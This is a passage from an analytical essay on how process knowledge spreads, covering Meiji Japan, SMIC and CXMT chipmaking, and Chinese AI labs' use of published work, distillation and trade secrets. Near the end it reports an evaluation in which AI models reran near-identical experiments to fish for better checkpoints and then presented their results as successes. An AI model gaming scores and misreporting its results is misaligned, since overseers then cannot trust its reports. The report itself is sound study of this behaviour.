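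The comparison with other countries provides weaker evidence. Industries with high scores did better in countries that spoke English, French, German or Italian than in countries with few technical books. But within those four language groups, the estimates add up to a link between scores and growth that is close to zero. Juhász and colleagues reason that Japan gained more because it started later and had more to learn. That is plausible, but it means most of the evidence for a large effect comes from Japan.

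Japan also imported much process knowledge. One of its purchasing agents had recommended importing an instructor, or "live machine", with each machine. The government hired 2,400 foreigners, who provided 9,506 person-years of training, and sent Japanese students abroad. It made elementary schooling compulsory in 1872 and founded an engineering college that taught in English from British manuals.

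Juhász and colleagues note that the hiring of foreigners peaked by 1875, well before manufactured exports took off. This suggests that books mattered more than foreign teachers, but it isn't conclusive, because students whom the foreigners taught in the 1870s would have been running factories by the late 1880s. Cotton mills that employed at least one college-educated engineer were more productive than those that didn't, but the engineers had also read the manuals, so it is hard to separate what they learned from books from what they learned from people.

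Some direct evidence shows people using the books. Ishikawa Masatatsu, the adviser behind Japan's first cotton-spinning mill, could not read English, so he had an English book on spinning translated into Dutch, which took a year. Later, several large mills trained workers with translated catalogues and instructions from Platt Brothers, a British maker of textile machines. These workers had the machines in front of them as they learned, and the seller wanted the mills to succeed.

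Juhász and colleagues conclude that readable technical knowledge was necessary for industrialisation but not sufficient. This fits their evidence and counts against the idea that written instructions hardly matter because the real skill is tacit. However, the books mostly described established methods, since the patents used for the scores were between 28 and 130 years old when the exports grew. Chinese engineers can already read the equivalent literature on chips and AI, so export controls can withhold only the much smaller part that companies keep secret.

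### What each recipient lacked

| Recipient | What it had | What it lacked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moses Brown before Slater arrived | Money, craftsmen and a rough copy of the machine | An accurate design and someone who had worked in a good mill | A machine that worked poorly |
| Soviet chip industry | Stolen chips and designs, and some Western equipment | Reliable access to new tools, and factories able to improve on copies | Remained years behind |
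| Chinese steel plants without Soviet experts | Soviet machines and blueprints | Training | A gain that faded within about 20 years |
| Japan before the 1880s | Foreign instructors and access to British machines | Technical books that most educated people could read | Exports remained mostly unprocessed goods |

A lack of process knowledge did the most lasting harm at the steel plants, the best-measured case, and probably contributed to the difficulties in Rhode Island and the Soviet Union. In all three cases, people had a machine or a copy of one but could not get full value from it. The Soviet chemical plants suggest that training is not enough if managers have no reason to apply it.

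These cases are weaker evidence of what happens when a country cannot get a tool at all. The Chinese plants that received no Soviet machines fell at most 12 per cent behind those that received machines alone, and later drew level. But they had old furnaces that could still make steel. A missing tool does more harm when older equipment cannot do the job, or can do it only at much greater cost. The CoCom controls are the closest test of this, and the Pentagon's estimates suggest that losing easy access to Western equipment set the Soviet chip industry back several years.

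Of these cases, the Soviet Union's recall of its experts from China in 1960 was the most effective at denying process knowledge. The experts worked for the government that recalled them, so they left within weeks and took their documents. For over a century, Britain had threatened workers with penalties for emigrating, but those who wanted to leave still left. The 2022 US rule that stopped American engineers from servicing advanced Chinese chip factories worked more like the Soviet recall. Their employers withdrew them, whereas a government has much less power over an engineer who wants to take a job abroad.

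Of the four cases, only Japan was clearly held back by a lack of written instructions, and it lacked a whole technical literature. The Soviet Union stole designs and the untrained steel plants had blueprints, but neither could turn them into a lasting advantage. Withholding one more document from an engineer who already has a good technical library will usually hold that engineer back much less than having no library held back Japan, unless the document answers a question that the engineer's own factory has been stuck on for years.

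## How Chinese chipmakers gained process knowledge

Chinese chipmakers faced much the same problem as the steel plants that received Soviet machines without Soviet experts. They could buy most of the equipment that foreign factories used, and some obtained foreign documents, but they still had to learn to make good chips. They learned by hiring people with the right experience, working with foreign partners and running production lines at a loss for years. Outsiders can't observe this skill directly, so they mostly judge it by yield.

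### Why yield measures process knowledge

Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, and a mistake at any step can ruin the chip. If a chip has probability p of surviving each of n steps, the share of chips that survive them all is Y = pⁿ.

If a chip takes 1,000 steps to make, a factory that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time produces about 37 per cent working chips. At 99.99 per cent, it produces about 90 per cent. Two such factories could own identical machines and follow the same recipe, but the engineers at the better one have probably found and fixed many more small faults, like the cooling hose at Intel.

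In a real factory, a few bad steps usually cause most of the losses, so engineers often count fatal defects instead. If there are D defects per square centimetre and a chip covers A square centimetres, a common approximation for the yield is Y = e^(−AD). Suppose one factory has 0.1 defects per square centimetre and another has 0.2. Their yields are about 90 and 82 per cent on a phone chip of 1 square centimetre, but about 55 and 30 per cent on an AI chip of 6 square centimetres. A factory can therefore have a high yield on phone chips and still lose most of its AI chips.

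Yield is an imperfect measure of skill, because worse machines also lower it. Yield estimates may also differ in what they count as a working chip, because companies keep their figures secret and can sell a partly defective chip with the faulty part switched off.

### Learning from production

The cost per chip usually falls as a factory makes more chips. Economists describe this with a learning curve, C(Q) = C₁Q^(−b), where C₁ is the cost of the first chip, Q is the number made so far and b measures how fast the firm learns. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost per chip by 2^(−b).

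Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, estimated this curve for seven generations of DRAM between 1974 and 1992. On average, each doubling of experience cut costs by about 20 per cent, which makes b about 0.32. A newcomer with an eighth of the leader's experience is three doublings behind, so its costs would be nearly twice the leader's.

Firms also learned from each other. They learned about three times as much from making an extra chip themselves as from another firm making one, whether or not that firm was in the same country. This helps latecomers, because the rest of the industry has made many more chips than they have. If rivals have made 30 million chips, a newcomer learns about as much from those as it would from making 10 million itself.

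Irwin and Klenow found only weak evidence that experience with one generation of memory chips made the next one cheaper to produce, so practice on older chips may help latecomers less than they hope. Their data also come from a time when machine suppliers and engineers could work with all the leading firms, and much of the learning probably spread through those contacts. American controls now block some of them for Chinese firms.

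### SMIC's recruits and suppliers

SMIC began by hiring from its main rival, TSMC, and had lured 100 of its employees by 2003, according to *The Shapeshifting Evolution of Chinese Technology Acquisition* (Brazil, 2025). TSMC sued SMIC twice over trade secrets, and SMIC paid millions to settle.

Its best-known recruit, Liang Mong-song, had been a senior researcher at TSMC and then helped Samsung develop its 14-nanometre process. Liang became SMIC's joint chief executive in October 2017, and two years later the company was making 14-nanometre chips in volume. Chinese press reports credit Liang with raising the yield of that process from 3 to 95 per cent in 298 days. In a resignation letter in December 2020, Liang wrote that he and about 2,000 engineers had taken SMIC from 28 to 7 nanometres in three years, which would normally take ten or more. (He stayed in the end.)

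Liang was in a dispute with SMIC's board when he wrote the letter, so he had reason to stress his own role. SMIC had also already been making chips for more than 15 years when he arrived. In 2015 it had set up a joint company with Huawei, Qualcomm and the Belgian research centre imec to develop 14-nanometre chips. Still, the speed of the change would be hard to explain without the involvement of someone who had helped bring such a process into production before.

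Joint ventures played an even larger role in the industry's early years. Hua Hong NEC, a venture with the Japanese company NEC, began making memory chips in Shanghai in 1999 using NEC's process.

SMIC tried its newest processes on easier products first. According to ChinaTalk's *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*, a 2023 discussion among industry analysts, SMIC used its first process more advanced than 14 nanometres to make a chip for mining Bitcoin. It used the next, at roughly 7 nanometres, to make the processor for a Huawei phone, and then used the same generation for Huawei's much larger Ascend AI chips.

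Foreign suppliers also helped SMIC's staff get good results from the machines. Applied Materials sells service contracts with most of its equipment, and its engineers maintain the machines and help customers tune them. One analyst in the ChinaTalk discussion argued that an engineer asked to help with 36-nanometre copper lines should have realised that the customer was making 7-nanometre chips.

Chinese toolmakers also learn from the imported machines. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) reports that Chinese factories often install a domestic machine next to a foreign one and constantly run the same experiments on both. Engineers can then find out which differences matter, much as Intel's engineers did by comparing two factories.

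### CXMT's German inheritance

CXMT started in Hefei in 2016 with no memory technology of its own. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, traces its first designs to Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT's managers have said they obtained about 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents, and the company licensed many of its patents in 2019. The most valuable technology it gained was a memory cell that buries a control wire in a trench, which saves space and reduces leakage.

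CXMT also hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years developing memory at Qimonda and its parent companies. He could tell the engineers which of Qimonda's choices to keep and how to get a cell that worked in a laboratory into volume production. Other recruits came from Micron, Samsung and Taiwanese firms. Wang and colleagues conclude that the documents got CXMT started but it has kept advancing because of its people.

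That is probably true of Qimonda's documents, which were already years out of date when CXMT began. But South Korean prosecutors believe CXMT also used a much newer document, and that it mattered a great deal.

### The Samsung notebook

In December 2025 prosecutors in Seoul charged ten people with leaking Samsung's 18-nanometre DRAM process to CXMT. Samsung had spent about 1.6 trillion won (roughly $1.1 billion) on developing the DRAM. The prosecutors allege that a Samsung engineer who was leaving for CXMT in 2016 copied out hundreds of production steps by hand. The notes covered equipment, the order of the steps and ways to improve yield, according to a news-agency report carried by 96.3 Jack FM. *China's CXMT Stole Samsung's Semiconductor Technology* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2026) says the notes were 12 pages long.

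Much of the detail comes from a former Samsung manager surnamed Jeon, who was one of CXMT's first Korean recruits. A court convicted Jeon in April 2026. According to TechSpot, Jeon testified that CXMT lacked basic laboratory facilities and that its managers wanted Samsung's recipe from the start.

*"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026), a Korean account of Jeon's appeal, reports that Jeon said CXMT's own first recipe was poor. After the engineer with the notes arrived, CXMT quickly completed a 615-step recipe, and the order of the steps hardly changed afterwards. In 2018, CXMT ordered the equipment for a production line all at once, for 1.5 trillion won. Jeon argued that no company would do this without a recipe it was sure would work.

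The twelve pages of notes covered about 600 steps, or about 50 a page, so each step got perhaps one line. A beginner could have done very little with that. But CXMT had several former Samsung engineers who could fill in what the notes left out and could ask the man who had written them. CXMT could also still buy the foreign machines it needed. Soviet scientists had none of this help when they worked from Fuchs's description of the atomic bomb.

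The engineers also knew that the recipe worked, so when a result was bad, CXMT could look for faults in its own copy. A team inventing a process doesn't know whether one setting is wrong or the whole approach will fail. CXMT still had to do some troubleshooting, since prosecutors told the press that the former employee had also "corrected and verified" the information, according to Wccftech's *Former Samsung Executives And Employees Charged For Leaking Billion-Dollar 10nm DRAM Tech*.

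It isn't certain how much the notebook contributed. Most of the other defendants say they did not know of any stolen recipe and that former Samsung engineers developed the process from their combined experience and memory. *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고* (이, 2026) reports that the recipe grew from 536 to 615 steps after CXMT hired a specialist in ion implanters, so that recruit may also have contributed. Investigators also found photographs of Samsung's recipe (채), so CXMT may have had more than the notebook.

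Jeon said at the first trial that former Samsung engineers could reconstruct the recipe from memory, but on appeal he said they could not. Each answer suited his defence at the time. In October 2026 the appeal court cut his sentence from seven years to five, partly because he was helping to establish the facts in related cases.

Prosecutors have stronger evidence in a comparison that found a 98.2 per cent match between CXMT's materials and Samsung's, according to VnExpress' *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*. Several engineers working separately from memory would probably not reproduce the original that closely. But all DRAM makers use many of the same steps, so the figure would be more informative alongside a similar comparison between Samsung and SK Hynix.

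Even with the recipe, CXMT took years to become good at production. It announced its first mass-produced DRAM in 2019 and, according to Korean accounts, succeeded in producing 18-nanometre memory in 2023. That year its production costs were still more than twice its revenue, partly because memory prices had slumped. Hefei's government funds kept financing the company while it learned, and by the end of 2025, the year of its first annual profit, it had accumulated losses of about 36.7 billion yuan.

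### The lithography prototype

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV lithography machine early that year. The team included former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names. Recruits received signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan. About 100 recent graduates took apart and rebuilt components from ASML machines while a camera filmed each desk. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

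The former ASML engineers know which approaches worked, so the team can avoid many of ASML's mistakes. They are less likely to know how ASML's suppliers make their parts. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) notes that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers and that an EUV machine has more than 100,000 components. The German company Zeiss, for example, makes the mirrors, which must be almost perfectly smooth.

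By August 2026 the prototype had still made no chips, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a separate 15-watt EUV light source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production. ASML's light source had to reach about 250 watts before customers could use EUV in volume, because a weak source takes too long to expose each wafer. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, was also cautious about the October announcements.

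Low and colleagues use ASML's history to estimate when China will catch up, and suggest the late 2030s as a starting point for commercial-scale EUV. This is consistent with the 2028 or 2030 dates, since a machine can print a few working chips many years before a factory can depend on it. ASML had a prototype in 2001, and its customers sold the first chips made with EUV in 2019. The Chinese team should be faster because it knows what it is trying to build, but it also has to create the kinds of suppliers that ASML could find in Europe, America and Japan.

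Chinese firms have made more progress with the older immersion DUV machines. Production began by July 2026, according to Li (2026) in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*. James puts the rate at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. Even these older machines may depend on foreign parts, because the leading Chinese model uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*. Huawei is paying for much of the development and pressing SMIC to use the machines. Using them at SMIC should help, because toolmakers need a working factory to find out what goes wrong.

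### Yield, output and cost

Published estimates of SMIC's yield vary widely. In 2023 an analyst on ChinaTalk repeated hearsay that SMIC had about twice as many defects per square centimetre as TSMC, and doubted that the yield of SMIC's phone chips was as low as 10 per cent. Copies of the same phone chip performed similarly, which usually means a process is well controlled. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that SMIC's yield on advanced chips was less than a third of TSMC's and its prices were 40 to 50 per cent higher. A year later the newspaper put the yield of Huawei's Ascend chips at close to 40 per cent, up from about 20 per cent.

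The optimistic and pessimistic figures could both be right, but for different products. In the earlier example, a factory with twice as many defects had a yield of 82 per cent on phone chips but only 30 per cent on large AI chips. The reported rise in yield from 20 to 40 per cent halved the number of wafers Huawei needed for each working chip, without any new machines.

Output is just as uncertain. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while the Financial Times had reported plans for 400,000. Huawei has since sold far more than either figure, but TSMC could have made most of the dies, so SMIC's share is unknown.

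CXMT has published more because it was preparing to sell shares. The table compares it with its rivals, using estimates from Wang and colleagues.

| Measure | CXMT | Rivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Production capacity at the end of 2026, in wafers a month | About 350,000 | Samsung 720,000; SK Hynix 595,000; Micron 385,000 |
| Cost per bit of DDR5, a current type of ordinary memory | More than 30 per cent above rivals | – |
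| Yield on its main DRAM process | Probably below the rivals' level | 85–90 per cent once mature |
| Yield on HBM3, an older high-bandwidth memory, with eight layers | About 25 per cent | – |
| Capacity devoted to high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2026, in wafers a month | Nearly 30,000 | – |

CXMT makes less memory than its capacity suggests. Wang and colleagues expect it to have about 17 per cent of the world's DRAM capacity by the end of 2027 but to ship only 12 per cent of the world's DRAM that year. Those figures imply that a CXMT wafer holds about 70 per cent as much usable memory as an average one. This estimate is rough because it compares capacity at the end of the year with shipments over the whole year.

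Nobody outside CXMT has measured its yield of high-bandwidth memory, so the estimate comes from a model. The model assumes that 35 per cent of the memory dies work and 70 per cent of the stacks survive assembly, which gives an overall yield of about 25 per cent (0.35 × 0.70). If either assumption is off by ten percentage points, the yield could be anywhere from 18 to 32 per cent.

CXMT can still make money because AI companies' demand has caused a severe shortage of memory. Its operating margin reached about 70 per cent in early 2026 despite its higher costs, so customers are now paying for it to learn through production. In September it announced mass production of its fifth generation of DRAM (김, 2026, *"메모리 1군 진입" 자신감… 5세대 D램 양산 공식화한 CXMT*). In October it said it had finished validating engineering samples of its sixth generation (반, 2026, *또 허풍?… CXMT 삼전닉스보다 메모리 기술 앞선다*). Neither milestone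 is evidence of good yield, because a company can start mass production while still discarding many of its chips.

### Missing tools or missing skill

One way to separate the two causes is to compare generations for which SMIC could and could not get the necessary lithography machines.

| Generation | TSMC in production | SMIC in production | Could SMIC get the lithography machines TSMC had used? |
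| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16/14 nanometres | 2015 | 2019 | Yes |
| 7 nanometres | 2018 | 2023 | Largely; TSMC's first version did not use EUV |
| 5 nanometres | 2020 | 2025, with less dense circuits | No |

SMIC was four years behind before the United States restricted its equipment, so that delay must have come mostly from its limited skill and money and its late start. The controls did not obviously make the gap much longer, since it was about five years at the next two generations. But Liang's team had been catching up quickly, and might have narrowed the gap if it had had EUV machines.

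The dates also don't show cost or volume, which the lack of EUV machines probably affects more. Without EUV, a factory has to print the finest patterns in several passes. If this adds 100 steps and each succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, the factory loses nearly a tenth of the chips that would otherwise have worked, however skilled its engineers are. The ban therefore explains part of SMIC's low yield, but nobody can calculate how much without knowing how SMIC would perform with TSMC's machines.

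Memory gives a cleaner comparison because the lack of EUV does not explain CXMT's delay. CXMT's fifth generation of DRAM is roughly equivalent to one that Micron introduced in 2021 without EUV. CXMT reached it more than five years after Micron. It may have had trouble getting other machines, but it was also founded only in 2016, while Micron had made DRAM for decades. Wang and colleagues attribute CXMT's low yields to both equipment and know-how, and do not estimate how much of the delay each caused.

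A lack of skill probably explains more of the trouble with stacking memory dies, because packaging equipment faces fewer export controls. Thin dies crack, warp or bond badly, and leading suppliers have the same problems with their newest products. However, under the assumed yields, CXMT loses more high-bandwidth memory while making the dies than while stacking them, so better packaging engineers alone would not solve its problem.

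Fujian Jinhua, another Chinese memory company, had documents and an experienced partner but lost its access to tools. A former Micron employee had taken about 900 confidential files to the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, which was developing DRAM with Jinhua. UMC later pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft, while a court acquitted Jinhua. After BIS put Jinhua on the Entity List in October 2018, American suppliers withdrew their engineers, UMC suspended the joint work, and Jinhua's plans for mass production stalled. The stolen documents were of little use without machines, service and the partner's know-how, but Jinhua lost all three within days, so this case can't show which loss mattered most.

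Over time, a shortage of machines and a lack of know-how become harder to separate as causes, because engineers with fewer machines get less practice. CXMT's slow progress in high-bandwidth memory also has a commercial cause. Ordinary DRAM currently earns the company more money and gives over three times as many bits per wafer, so at the end of 2025 CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory. It could have given its engineers more practice making high-bandwidth memory on the machines it already had.

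## How Chinese AI laboratories gained methods and experience

Chinese AI laboratories also needed skills that no supplier could simply deliver, but they had an easier start than SMIC or CXMT. AI researchers publish much of their written work, developers can train one model on another's answers, and a small experiment can take hours, whereas processing a wafer takes weeks.

### What a training team has to know

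A team building a large model starts with the data. It has trillions of words of text to choose from, much of it repetitive or wrong, and must decide how much of the selection should be code, mathematics or ordinary prose. A bad mixture may become obvious only after weeks of expensive computing.

Once the run starts, the team watches the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. The loss should fall steadily, but sometimes it jumps, and someone has to judge whether it will recover by itself. Meta published a logbook of such decisions with *OPT* (2022), its paper on an early large language model. Hardware failures forced the researchers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in about two months. When the loss got out of control, they went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowered the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step.

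Larger clusters break down more often. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions to training in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 2,048 chips would stop about once a day. The speed of Meta's chips also varied by 1 to 2 per cent over the day because of the midday heat. Teams write software to find the broken part and restart the run, but first they have to learn which faults to look for.

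The hardest part is probably judging which results from small experiments will hold at full size. Researchers often fit a curve to the results of small runs, such as L(C) = E + A·C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the amount of computing, and E, A and b are constants. Suppose a new method lowers A by 3 per cent but also b from 0.06 to 0.05. In the small test, the part of the loss that training can still remove is 3 per cent lower. With 1,000 times as much computing, it is about 4 per cent higher than without the method. A team that tested at only one small size would adopt the method and make its full-size model worse.

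### What DeepSeek wrote down

DeepSeek's papers show how a laboratory can start from other people's published work. *DeepSeek LLM* (2024), on the company's first general language model, says the design largely followed Meta's Llama. Anyone could study Llama because Meta had released the weights and described the architecture. DeepSeek needed no licence to read this, since American export rules exempt published information. The same paper reports that DeepSeek used small training runs to predict accurately the performance of models trained with 1,000 times as much computing.

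By December 2024 DeepSeek had V3, a model largely of its own design. Its technical report describes the engineering in unusual detail. DeepSeek stored many of the model's numbers in 8 bits instead of the usual 16, which saves time and memory but lets rounding errors build up. Its engineers found that the chips added these numbers too imprecisely, so they moved the running totals to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 values. They tested the method on two smaller models first. They also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 chip to manage communication, because the chip's connections had been slowed.

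The report gives much less detail about the data. It says that V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with a larger share of mathematics and programming than before, but doesn't give the proportions or the sources. It also says little about failures. The well-known cost of $5.6 million covers only the final training and excludes earlier research and trial runs. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) cites expert estimates closer to half a billion dollars. Much of the difference presumably paid for chips that DeepSeek kept and experiments it never described.

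In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through problems before answering. The R1 paper explains the main method, reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and the training rewards the correct ones. The paper also briefly describes two approaches that DeepSeek tried and abandoned.

Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University then tried the published method on the same mid-sized model that DeepSeek had used in one of its experiments (Yu and colleagues, *DAPO*, 2025). DeepSeek's version had scored 47 per cent on a difficult mathematics competition, while the researchers' first attempt scored 30 per cent. They found that the model had stopped exploring new solutions and that some of the rewards were misleading. After they made four changes, their version reached 50 per cent with half as many training steps as DeepSeek's.

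Yu and colleagues complained that the leading laboratories concealed important details, much as Collins's laser builders had. But Yu's team published its solution within about two months of the R1 paper, while Western physicists failed for 20 years to repeat the sapphire measurement. The team could rerun its experiment whenever it had free chips, and the computer recorded everything. This supports the suspicion that AI researchers' process knowledge is easier to rebuild than chip engineers', at least for a skilled team with enough computing power.

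Open release also brings know-how back to the laboratory. Alvin Graylin told DW that it lets Chinese laboratories enlist AI developers around the world to improve and test their models. Chinese and American companies also learn from each other. In early 2024, DeepSeek was following Meta. In July 2026, according to Asia Times, the American company Thinking Machines Lab said it had largely modelled the architecture of its Inkling model on DeepSeek-V3.

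### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

CXMT's first good recipe seems to have come with engineers from Samsung. DeepSeek depended much less on foreign recruits. Zegart and Johnston traced the careers of the people named on its first five papers and found affiliations for 201 of them. Of these, 111 had only been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution, 31 of them for one year.

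A year can be long enough to learn a great deal, since the Glasgow physicists needed only a few weeks beside a Russian colleague, but what people learn depends on where they spend it. The 49 researchers were spread across 65 American institutions, with no more than three at any one. Most were universities or hospitals that have never trained a leading language model, so the researchers probably gained general research skills more than practical knowledge of running a large cluster.

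The figures come from OpenAlex, a catalogue of publications, and seem to combine the records of different people with the same name. They show DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although other accounts place his education and career in China. They also list at least one current author at a Boston children's hospital. Such mistakes probably add foreign jobs more often than they remove them, so the share who never left China may be higher than reported. Someone who never left China could still have trained with a foreign organization. For example, Daya Guo, one of R1's core contributors, did a doctorate jointly with Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing.

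A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution covered seven DeepSeek papers and found a similar pattern, with 145 of 271 authors having spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Thirty-one people had worked on all seven papers, as many as had worked on all of the first five, which suggests that DeepSeek has mostly kept its core team together. Only ten of the 31 had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. If the records are right, foreign experience may therefore matter more in the core team than the overall figure suggests.

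DeepSeek's staff also had several years of practice on American hardware. The company grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100s. By the time BIS banned further sales in 2022, its engineers had learned to keep thousands of chips working together.

### Distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, lets a laboratory acquire some of an ability without working out how to produce it. DeepSeek's R1 paper compares this with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek first trained a mid-sized model by reinforcement learning and got the score of 47 per cent that Yu and colleagues later tried to match. It then trained the same starting model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, which took less computing power and produced a score of 73 per cent.

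American laboratories say Chinese competitors have done this to their models on a huge scale. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House China committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access limits and systematically collected its models' answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to question its Claude models. Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba in June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. It raised the figure again in September, according to a news report carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd.

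| Company accused | When Anthropic made the accusation | Alleged exchanges with Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | More than 13 million |
| Alibaba | June 2026, for 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | September 2026, for May to July | More than 151 million |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their figures can't be added together. The number of exchanges is also only a rough guide to their value. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are fewer than a fifth of the examples in its own R1 experiment, but according to Anthropic, some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which is much more useful for training than the answer alone. DeepSeek also had Claude grade other answers for use in reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released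 a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic, which made the accusations, has a commercial interest in stopping its competitors and has long supported export controls. It says it traced some of the accounts to particular researchers through technical data, but it has not published that data. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American charge that Moonshot had distilled American models, and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique. This view of the technique has some support, since Thinking Machines used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train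 Inkling. Anthropic also distils its own models, but it objects to the fake accounts and the breach of its terms.

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because a laboratory needs advanced chips to do it at scale. This is only partly convincing, because Anthropic's own suppliers provide the computing that produces Claude's answers, and training on a finished set of answers takes far less computing than training a large model from scratch. The argument is stronger when the copier uses Claude to write thousands of tasks and then trains its own model on them by reinforcement learning, because that requires generating a great many attempts.

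Distillation also teaches the copying lab's staff fairly little about how to surpass the model they copied. The R1 paper says that going beyond current limits may still require stronger starting models and more reinforcement learning.

### Buying expert skill as data

Laboratories can also buy files that record specialists' skills. AI companies used to collect most of their training data from the internet, but they now pay specialists to write it. An experienced accountant, for example, might set a realistic task, supply the necessary documents and list what a good answer must include. A model can then attempt the task thousands of times and receive a score for each attempt. The accountant may never have explained these standards so fully to a trainee. Companies are codifying such know-how on an industrial scale, and the same file can be sold to any number of customers.

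In *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (2026), Dagher writes that American firms are selling training data to Chinese laboratories, and that American policymakers have focused on chips and ignored these sales. Dagher names Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor as major American data providers, and argues that the government could stop the sales using existing law.

A sale of data would be much easier to license than a researcher's experience, because it has a seller, a buyer and a contract. The exemption for published work would not apply, since the data is valuable largely because it is private. But officials would have to decide which files matter. A set of accounting problems does not describe how to make any item on the control list, but another set might help a model design chips. Chinese firms could also respond to a ban by hiring their own specialists. A ban would probably set them back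 most in areas where the best experts work in America, such as advanced chip design.

### The Google files

In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco found that Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, had stolen thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as one computer.

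While still at Google, Ding founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to train large models. Prosecutors pointed to documents in which he planned to replicate Google's computing platform and upgrade it for China's needs (Business Today, 2026). The jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The judge later set aside the espionage convictions because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that his theft would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September 2026 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

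The theft charges did not depend on whether anyone had built a working system from the files, so the verdict is poor evidence of how useful the files were. Unlike most thieves, Ding had worked on the systems involved and could explain part of what he took. But much of the material concerned chips that Google designs for itself, and Zhisuan would have had to adapt the software to other hardware without help from the people who wrote it. The documents might have been more useful to a company like ByteDance, which already runs large clusters and would know which of its problems Google had solved.

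### Whether AI agents can replace experience

If AI models could do the research themselves, a laboratory might not need much human process knowledge. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that comes close to measuring this. Epoch AI chose a published training method called SDPO, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It tested two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Each was given 3,000 hours of chip time and asked to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one.

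GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's gain, apparently by reusing older methods, or 35 per cent if the calculation ignores how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved about 2 per cent, effectively no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both models presented their results as successes in their final reports.

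Two newer models, which had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, did better than the older ones but didn't match the paper's score. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by rebuilding part of the method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. Even when the researchers gave Fable 5 the paper, it didn't match the original score.

A written hint therefore seems to help, but the test can't show by how much, because the newer models were also generally more capable. Even with the full method, the models had trouble making it work. Fable 5.1's failure resembles that of the sapphire groups before they went to Moscow, since it had a correct description but stopped trying when the first measurements were poor. These results come from a single method and a handful of attempts.

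OpenAI has had better results with routine work. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller OpenAI model after receiving only loose instructions. The same model could not invent a good method for Epoch, but here OpenAI's staff had presumably already built the code and tests it needed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 79 per cent of their assigned tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those in writing code that serves models to users. Watching for a failing run used to be a good example of experienced judgement, so software can now do at least some of the work that required it.

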